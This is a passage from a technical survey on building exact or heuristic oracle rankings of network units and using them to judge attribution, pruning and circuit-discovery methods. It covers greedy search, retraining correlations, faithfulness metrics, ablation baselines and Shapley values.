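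Two recent methods for ranking the regions of an image also build on greedy search. LiMA, by Chen and colleagues, fills the ranking from both ends. In each round, it scores every remaining region and puts the best one next at the front. It then takes the eight lowest-scoring regions and puts the least useful of them next at the back. Ranking 49 regions takes 805 evaluations of its objective, compared with 1,225 for ordinary greedy search, but the number of evaluations still grows with the square of the number of regions.

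*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids scoring every region at every step. Each phase scores all remaining regions once and accepts the best. It discards regions with very small gains, postpones those with middling gains, and rescores only a small group of leaders until their gains fall too far. The table shows the average model response (higher is better) as regions are added in ranked order, for images that the models classified correctly.

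| Model | Greedy: score, evaluations | PhaseWin: score, evaluations | Best other method: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.82, 1,736 | 0.80, 872 | 0.68 |
| CLIP RN101 | 0.65, 1,737 | 0.60, 951 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.79, 1,744 | 0.77, 908 | 0.61 |

PhaseWin reached 92% to 97% of the greedy score with about half the evaluations, so it is slightly too easy to match as a reference. Greedy search is the better choice when there is enough compute to run it, and PhaseWin is useful when an image has too many regions for greedy search.

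Neither method has the classical guarantee for greedy search. Gu and colleagues show why for an objective that rewards a set $X$ both for preserving the model's response $G$ when shown alone and for reducing it when hidden:

$$F(X) = G(X) + G(N) - G(N \setminus X).$$

Adding region $i$ increases $F$ by

$$\bigl[G(X \cup \{i\}) - G(X)\bigr] + \bigl[G(N \setminus X) - G(N \setminus (X \cup \{i\}))\bigr].$$

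If $i$ is added first, the first bracket is its effect alone and the second is its effect when every other region is visible. If $i$ is added last, the brackets swap values, so the total gain is the same. If $F$ is submodular, this gain can never rise as the set grows. Since it starts and ends at the same value, it must stay constant throughout, so $F$ can be submodular only if it is additive. The same argument applies to comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, which both Zhou and Shah, and Wang and Wang, used in their searches.

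Gu and colleagues prove guarantees for PhaseWin under other assumptions, including that the regions fall into groups and most of the gain comes from the first region chosen in each group. The ranking's score is guaranteed only if these assumptions hold for the model and image in question. The objective for a reference ranking should match the measures researchers use to score rankings, but LiMA's objective also rewards confident predictions and variety among the regions.

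### Testing a search on a known answer

Researchers can test a search on a network built so that they know the best subsets. For example, they could combine 16 independent copies of the four-unit example into a network of 64 units, with the points treated as units of loss that add up across groups. The lowest losses from removing zero to four units in one group are 0, 2, 1, 3 and 23. If $d(j)$ is the lowest loss from removing $j$ units in a group, the lowest loss from removing $K$ units across the first $g$ groups is

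$$B_g(K) = \min_{0 \le j \le 4}\bigl[B_{g-1}(K-j) + d(j)\bigr], \qquad B_0(0)=0,$$

with impossible combinations left out. This gives the exact optimum at every budget without testing $2^{64}$ sets.

At a budget of 16, the best choice is to remove b and c from eight groups, for a loss of 8. Greedy search removes a from all 16 groups, for a loss of 32. A search that tries to improve this set by swapping one unit at a time would get stuck, because any one swap raises the loss by at least 3. Two swaps together can lower the loss by 3 if they remove b and c from one group and restore a in two groups. EvoPress makes two or three swaps in four out of nine cases, so it could escape.

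Such a test shows which kinds of interaction between units make a search fail. A search that passes may still miss the optimum in a real network, whose units may interact differently.

### Choosing a search and stating the result

The choice depends mainly on the number of units and how long one evaluation takes. The table shows what one machine can compute in a day.

| Time per evaluation | Most units with every subset tested | Largest budget with every smaller one searched, 32 units | Most units in a full greedy ranking |
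|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 19 | 5 | 1,314 |
| 1 second | 16 | 4 | 415 |
| 10 seconds | 13 | 3 | 130 |

A practical order of decisions is as follows.

1. If every subset is affordable, test them all and use dynamic programming to build the oracle ranking.
2. If not, decide whether a narrower question is still useful, such as a few small budgets, one layer or larger groups of units. An exact answer to that question is a true bound within its limits.
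3. If the loss has a provable lower bound, use branch and bound or integer programming and report the range that contains the optimum.
4. Otherwise, run greedy or beam search for a reference ranking and evolutionary search for a separate reference set at each budget. Use several starting points, and increase the beam width or number of steps until the results stop improving.
5. Test the same search on a smaller version of the problem with a known optimum, and report how often it succeeds.

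The wording should match the search.

| Search | Justified claim |
|---|---|
| Every subset | "This is the best ranking for this network, data, removal method and measure." |
| Small budgets only | "These are the best sets of up to four units." |
| Groups of units | "This is the best set that keeps each pair of layers together." |
| Proven lower bound | "The lowest possible loss is between 2.6 and 3.0." |
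| Heuristic search | "This method's loss is at least 5 points above the minimum," or "We found no better set in 40,000 evaluations." |

If an attribution method finds a better set than the heuristic reference at a given budget, that set should replace the reference, and researchers should recalculate every method's regret at that budget. The new reference is the best known result, but a later search may improve on it.

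## What agreement with the oracle shows about an attribution method

An attribution method has low regret when developers can remove its lowest-ranked units together without much damage. A low-regret result applies only to the trained network, data, way of removing units and range of budgets tested. It doesn't show that the pruned network will still outperform one pruned by another method after retraining, that the top-ranked units explain how the network works, or that the method would do as well on a larger model.

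### The cost of ranking and the cost of the method

Some of a method's regret would remain with any ranking. Let $R_K$ be the first $K$ units of the oracle ranking, chosen here to minimise total removal loss. The regret of a method's prefix $P_K$ then has two parts:

$$D(P_K) - D(O_K) = \underbrace{D(R_K) - D(O_K)}_{\text{using one order}} + \underbrace{D(P_K) - D(R_K)}_{\text{using this method's order}}.$$

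In the four-unit example, the total loss over budgets one to three is 6 points for the oracle subsets, 9 for the best single ranking and 12 for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out therefore has a regret of 6 points, of which 3 come from using the same ranking for every budget and 3 from that ranking being worse than the best one.

The split works only for totals, because the second part can be negative at a single budget. At a budget of one, leave-one-out removes a and loses 2 points, while the oracle ranking removes b or c and loses 5, so the second part is 2 − 5 = −3.

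Better scores can reduce a method's shortfall from the oracle ranking, but not the oracle ranking's own shortfall from perfect overlap. In the 20-unit layer that Adamczewski and colleagues tested, the relative size of the two shortfalls depended on the task. For choosing units to remove, the oracle ranking fell 0.26 short of perfect overlap, and the best method fell a further 0.368 short. For choosing units to keep, the shortfalls were 0.4 and 0.148, so nearly three quarters of the total would remain under any score, provided that their oracle ranking is the true maximum.

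Near-ties can inflate the first part because winners picked by measurement error are unlikely to nest. Repeating the search on fresh data would help detect this, since only real conflicts between budgets would recur.

### Retraining

Developers usually retrain a network after pruning it, but an oracle ranking uses removal losses measured before retraining. Adamczewski and colleagues retrain the networks in their compression experiments but not in their benchmark.

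Feng and colleagues tested whether performance just after pruning predicts performance after retraining. For each network, they removed many different sets of the same size, recorded the training loss, retrained the network and measured its test accuracy. They count pruning by lowest loss as valid if the Kendall correlation between that loss and the final accuracy is below −0.2, with a p-value under 5%. This threshold is lenient because, without ties, a correlation of −0.2 means the network with the lower loss ends up more accurate in only 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

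Their smallest network, LeNet5-Mini, is the digit reader with 10 units per layer. They could search it exhaustively one layer at a time. They repeated the retraining three times for each subset. The table shows some of the correlations.

| Share of the layer removed | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.60 | −0.76 | −0.71 |
| 50% | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.60 |
| 70% | −0.19 | −0.44 | −0.19 |
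| 80% | +0.24 | −0.44 | −0.09 |

Removing 20% to 80% of the units from a single layer gives 21 results, 17 of which meet the threshold. The four failures come from removing 70% or 80% of the first or third layer. Removing half of the units from two layers at once gives correlations of −0.05, −0.01 and −0.26, and removing half from all three gives −0.14, so only one of these four results meets the threshold.

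The 10-unit layer in Adamczewski and colleagues' benchmark is similar in size and task. Their removal test covers shares of 10% to 50%, where Feng and colleagues' correlations are fairly strong, while their keep test covers 50% to 90%, where the correlations weaken in two of the three layers. A good removal score is therefore more likely to hold after retraining than a good keep score.

The relationship almost disappears in larger networks. A useful criterion would give a clearly negative correlation, but the correlation was 0.02 for ResNet-56 and 0.01 for VGG-19, both trained on small photographs, and 0.19 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Pruning a ResNet-50 in five rounds, with retraining after each, gave correlations between −0.03 and 0.08.

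These results are weaker evidence against oracle subsets than they appear, because Feng and colleagues drew the sets at random in the larger networks. Choosing half the channels at random in many layers is very unlikely to produce a good subset. A network that gave all 1,000 ImageNet classes the same probability would have a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 1000 = 6.91$. Before retraining, their ten pruned vision transformers all did worse than this, with losses from 6.98 to 7.07. Small differences in loss between networks this badly damaged may have little to do with which one recovers best. It is still unknown whether a subset with a very low removal loss keeps its advantage in a large network.

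Feng and colleagues also pruned TinyLLaVA, a model with 3.1 billion parameters that answers questions about images, in four ways that left it with much lower losses. The two versions with the lowest loss after pruning had the lowest scores after retraining. However, the differences are tiny, with all the average scores between 61.0 and 61.4 after correcting the published averages, which divide the sum of five benchmark scores by four.

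Researchers could address this problem by defining $v(S)$ as accuracy after brief retraining and building the oracle ranking from those values. In the study, accuracy after 10% of the usual retraining was highly correlated with accuracy after all of it. A 10-unit layer would need 1,024 short training runs, far fewer than the 37,000 models in the study.

None of this affects developers who don't retrain. Feng and colleagues accept that oracle pruning still works without retraining. They cite SparseGPT, which prunes language models this way and outperforms magnitude pruning by using a Taylor-based estimate of the loss.

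### Different sets that do the same job

Research on circuits gives further evidence that different sets of units can work equally well. A *circuit* is a set of a network's components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on one task when researchers overwrite everything else. A common measure of success is *faithfulness*:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ measures performance on the task, $C$ is the circuit and $N$ is the full network. If we use $m$ as the value function $v$, this is the same as

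$$f(C) = 1 - \frac{D(N \setminus C)}{D(N)}.$$

Faithfulness is therefore a rescaled removal loss, and finding the best circuit of a given size is the same problem as finding the best units to keep.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found circuits in GPT-2-small for several simple tasks and then ran each circuit on the other tasks. The overlap between two circuits' components generally predicted how faithful one circuit was on the other's task (correlation 0.86), but it predicted this poorly when overlap was moderate. The circuit for naming a capital city's country and the circuit for naming a word's category had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit was 0.61 faithful on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit was only 0.2 faithful on the category task. The category circuit is much larger, and the Jaccard index is the same in both directions,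 so it can't capture the difference. It also counts every component equally, although a few connections, such as the one from the input to the first feed-forward layer, are often crucial.

Hanna and colleagues found a similar problem with comparing whole rankings. Their reference was activation patching, which replaces the signal on one connection with its value on a contrasting input and measures the effect. They compared two faster estimates of that effect, one using a single gradient and the other averaging gradients at several points between the two inputs. The single-gradient ranking agreed better with the reference across all 32,491 connections, but the averaged version produced circuits that were at least as faithful on all six tasks. The order of the connections that hardly matter dominates the correlation because they are the majority, but it doesn't affect the circuit. Among the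 top 50 or so connections, the averaged version agreed better with the reference.

Exhaustive searches can find many equally good answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every circuit as a separate network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. The full network has only 18 connections, so at least five of these circuits must have the same number of connections. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, a search of just the last few layers found 3,209 valid circuits.

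Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation needn't be unique if it helps people predict or control the network. This view is enough for pruning, since a developer needs only one good set, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know how the network computes its answer. High overlap with one recorded winning set doesn't show that the other winning sets are wrong, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

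One alternative is to drop overlap and measure performance at many sizes. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits in language models, measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them. One of their scores is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1:

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $k$ is the proportion of connections in the circuit and 0 is the best score. The other is the area under the curve, which rewards circuits that improve performance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) uses both scores again.

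As with any unknown budget, the average depends on the weight given to each size. The ten sizes are unevenly spaced, and the trapezoidal rule used to estimate the area gives more weight to sizes with wide gaps around them. The circuit with half of the connections gets 40% of the weight, and the full model, whose faithfulness is always 1, gets 25%. The four smallest circuits, with 1% of the connections or fewer, get 1.4% together. A method can therefore score well even if its small circuits are poor, although small circuits are the easiest to interpret and Hanna and colleagues aim for 1% to 2% of the connections.

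The benchmark also has no oracle ranking. Mueller and colleagues explain that the best attainable score in a realistic network is hard to predict. To have a known correct answer, they trained a small model to use a particular circuit and checked whether methods ranked the circuit's connections above the model's other connections. The best method scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

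### Damage from the act of removal

Li and Janson found that when a unit is removed, the value that replaces it can cause much of the drop in performance. Hase and colleagues explain that this matters when the units are input features because a network's response to altered inputs unlike any in its training data depends partly on its random starting weights and its designers' choices.

One example is a model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. A researcher measures a word's importance by replacing it with a special mask token and recording how far the model's confidence falls. The masked input is the same for every word, and the model was never trained on it. Suppose the model is 95% confident that "good" is positive. If its confidence for the mask happens to be 90%, the word gets an importance of 5 points, and if it happens to be 50%, the word gets 45.

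Hase and colleagues accept that removing the word caused the drop in either case. They object that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. They propose adding a copy of each training example with most of its words removed, so that the model is trained on such inputs. Adding the copies lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

The objection has less force for pruning. If a developer deletes a unit and doesn't retrain, the later layers will receive the same unfamiliar signals in everyday use as in the benchmark, so users will see the damage the benchmark measures. In that case the benchmark is still a fair test of which units to delete, but it can't show whether removing a unit does damage because the unit carries information or because its absence disrupts the layers after it.

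The replacement value can also change which attribution method ranks highest. *Back to the Baseline* compares more than 15 methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 images. The researchers deleted the most important pixels first and replaced them with noise, a constant colour, values from the surrounding area or a filtered version of the image. The ranking varied greatly with the replacement.

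This happens even in a linear model, where the best order depends on each feature's weight times the change in its value. Replacing features with zero therefore favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes every value by the same amount on average, so it favours the gradient alone. Neither method is better in general, because each suits a different definition of removal.

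Rankings were more stable in the insertion test, which starts from a fully replaced image and restores the most important pixels first. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, so stability alone doesn't make a test trustworthy. The paper also found a trade-off, since replacements that removed more information tended to produce stranger images.

Circuit research has the same difficulty. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often lead to significantly different faithfulness scores.

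Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), propose a test that avoids showing the classifier unfamiliar images. They train the classifier on images with one patch missing, delete each patch in turn, and correlate the drops in output with the attribution scores. They rank 23 methods this way and report that the results are consistent across training seeds and replacement values. The test deletes only one patch at a time, so its reference is leave-one-out, and it doesn't show whether a method can choose several patches to delete together.

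### Dividing credit and choosing sets

The Shapley value was designed to divide credit, not to choose a set. In Gourvès and colleagues' example with three features, the best order separated two interchangeable features, so no score that treats them equally could produce it. The regret comes from giving each feature a fixed score when the value of either interchangeable feature depends on whether the other is present. The split described earlier would still attribute all the regret to the method, because a perfect ranking exists.

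*Explaining by Removing* (2020) draws the same distinction for explanations. Methods that select features return a best set instead of dividing credit, so the axioms behind the Shapley value don't apply to them directly. Some of the axioms have close equivalents. For example, swapping a selected feature for an interchangeable one leaves the set equally good. The requirement that the scores sum to the total has no apparent equivalent.

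*Feature Importance* (2023) questions why a measure of importance should depend on every possible submodel, which is especially relevant to light pruning. The Shapley value gives equal weight to each number of other units that could be present when a unit is added. In a 20-unit layer, removing one to five units involves only the cases where 15 to 19 others are present, which make up a quarter of the weight. The rest of the weight goes to cases where removing the unit would leave more than five units missing.

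Some critics don't accept a difference in purpose as a defence. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that features irrelevant to a selected explanation can get higher Shapley values than relevant ones. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that even if attribution and selection measure different things, the scores would still mislead people, because advocates have justified them by promising that a feature with no influence scores zero. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that Shapley values are unreliable for selecting features because they can assign importance to irrelevant variables.

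Adamczewski and colleagues recommend the Shapley value for deciding which units to prune, so it is fair to judge it by the sets of units it selects. Low agreement with the oracle would count against using it for pruning, but wouldn't show that it divides credit among the units wrongly. High agreement wouldn't show that the division is right either, because any other numbers in the same order would get the same score.

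### From small image networks to language models

Results on layers of 10 or 20 units in a digit classifier are weak evidence about language models. Feng and colleagues found that the link between loss after pruning and final accuracy weakened when they made LeNet5-Mini deeper or wider, and when they replaced digits with harder images. Removal can also affect transformers differently, as the earlier comparison of zero and mean ablation showed.

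Even among language models, the best method varies. Mueller and colleagues tested exact activation patching, the equivalent of leave-one-out for connections, on sentences where the model must identify who received an object. On GPT-2-small it scored best of any method, at a distance of 0.02 from the full model's behaviour. On the larger Qwen-2.5 0.5B its distance was 0.49, compared with 0.01 for the best gradient-based estimate and 0.72 for random circuits. They suggest that the weaker result may be due to using too few examples, because exact patching is slow, and that the effects of connections measured one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

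A method's agreement with the oracle also depends on the task. One gradient-based method was best or joint best on several tasks, but on easy science questions with Llama-3.1 8B its distance from the oracle was 0.30, compared with 0.11 for a simpler method. A researcher who had tested only those several tasks would have recommended the wrong method for the science questions.

It is also hard to predict whether near-ties become more common with scale. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers of their tiny networks from two units to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as they trained a network on more tasks at once, up to about four. Language models are much larger than these networks but also perform many more tasks, so the two trends would have opposite effects. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not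 apply to large models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale needs to demonstrate it.

Exact tests on language models are already feasible if the units are large enough. Su and colleagues stored losses for Llama-3.1-8B that cover all 14,892 sets of one to six layer pairs. Dynamic programming could turn these losses into an oracle ranking for those budgets, and researchers could then score leave-one-out and other methods against it.

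Mixtral 8x7B offers a second test, with smaller units. Each layer has eight experts and uses two for each token, so researchers can remove up to six. There are 246 ways to remove one to six experts from a layer, or 7,872 across all 32 layers if researchers prune one layer at a time. Measuring the whole model's loss for each would take about 22 hours at ten seconds per evaluation. This would produce 32 exact oracle rankings from a working language model, one per layer, which is enough to see whether the same attribution method comes first in most layers.
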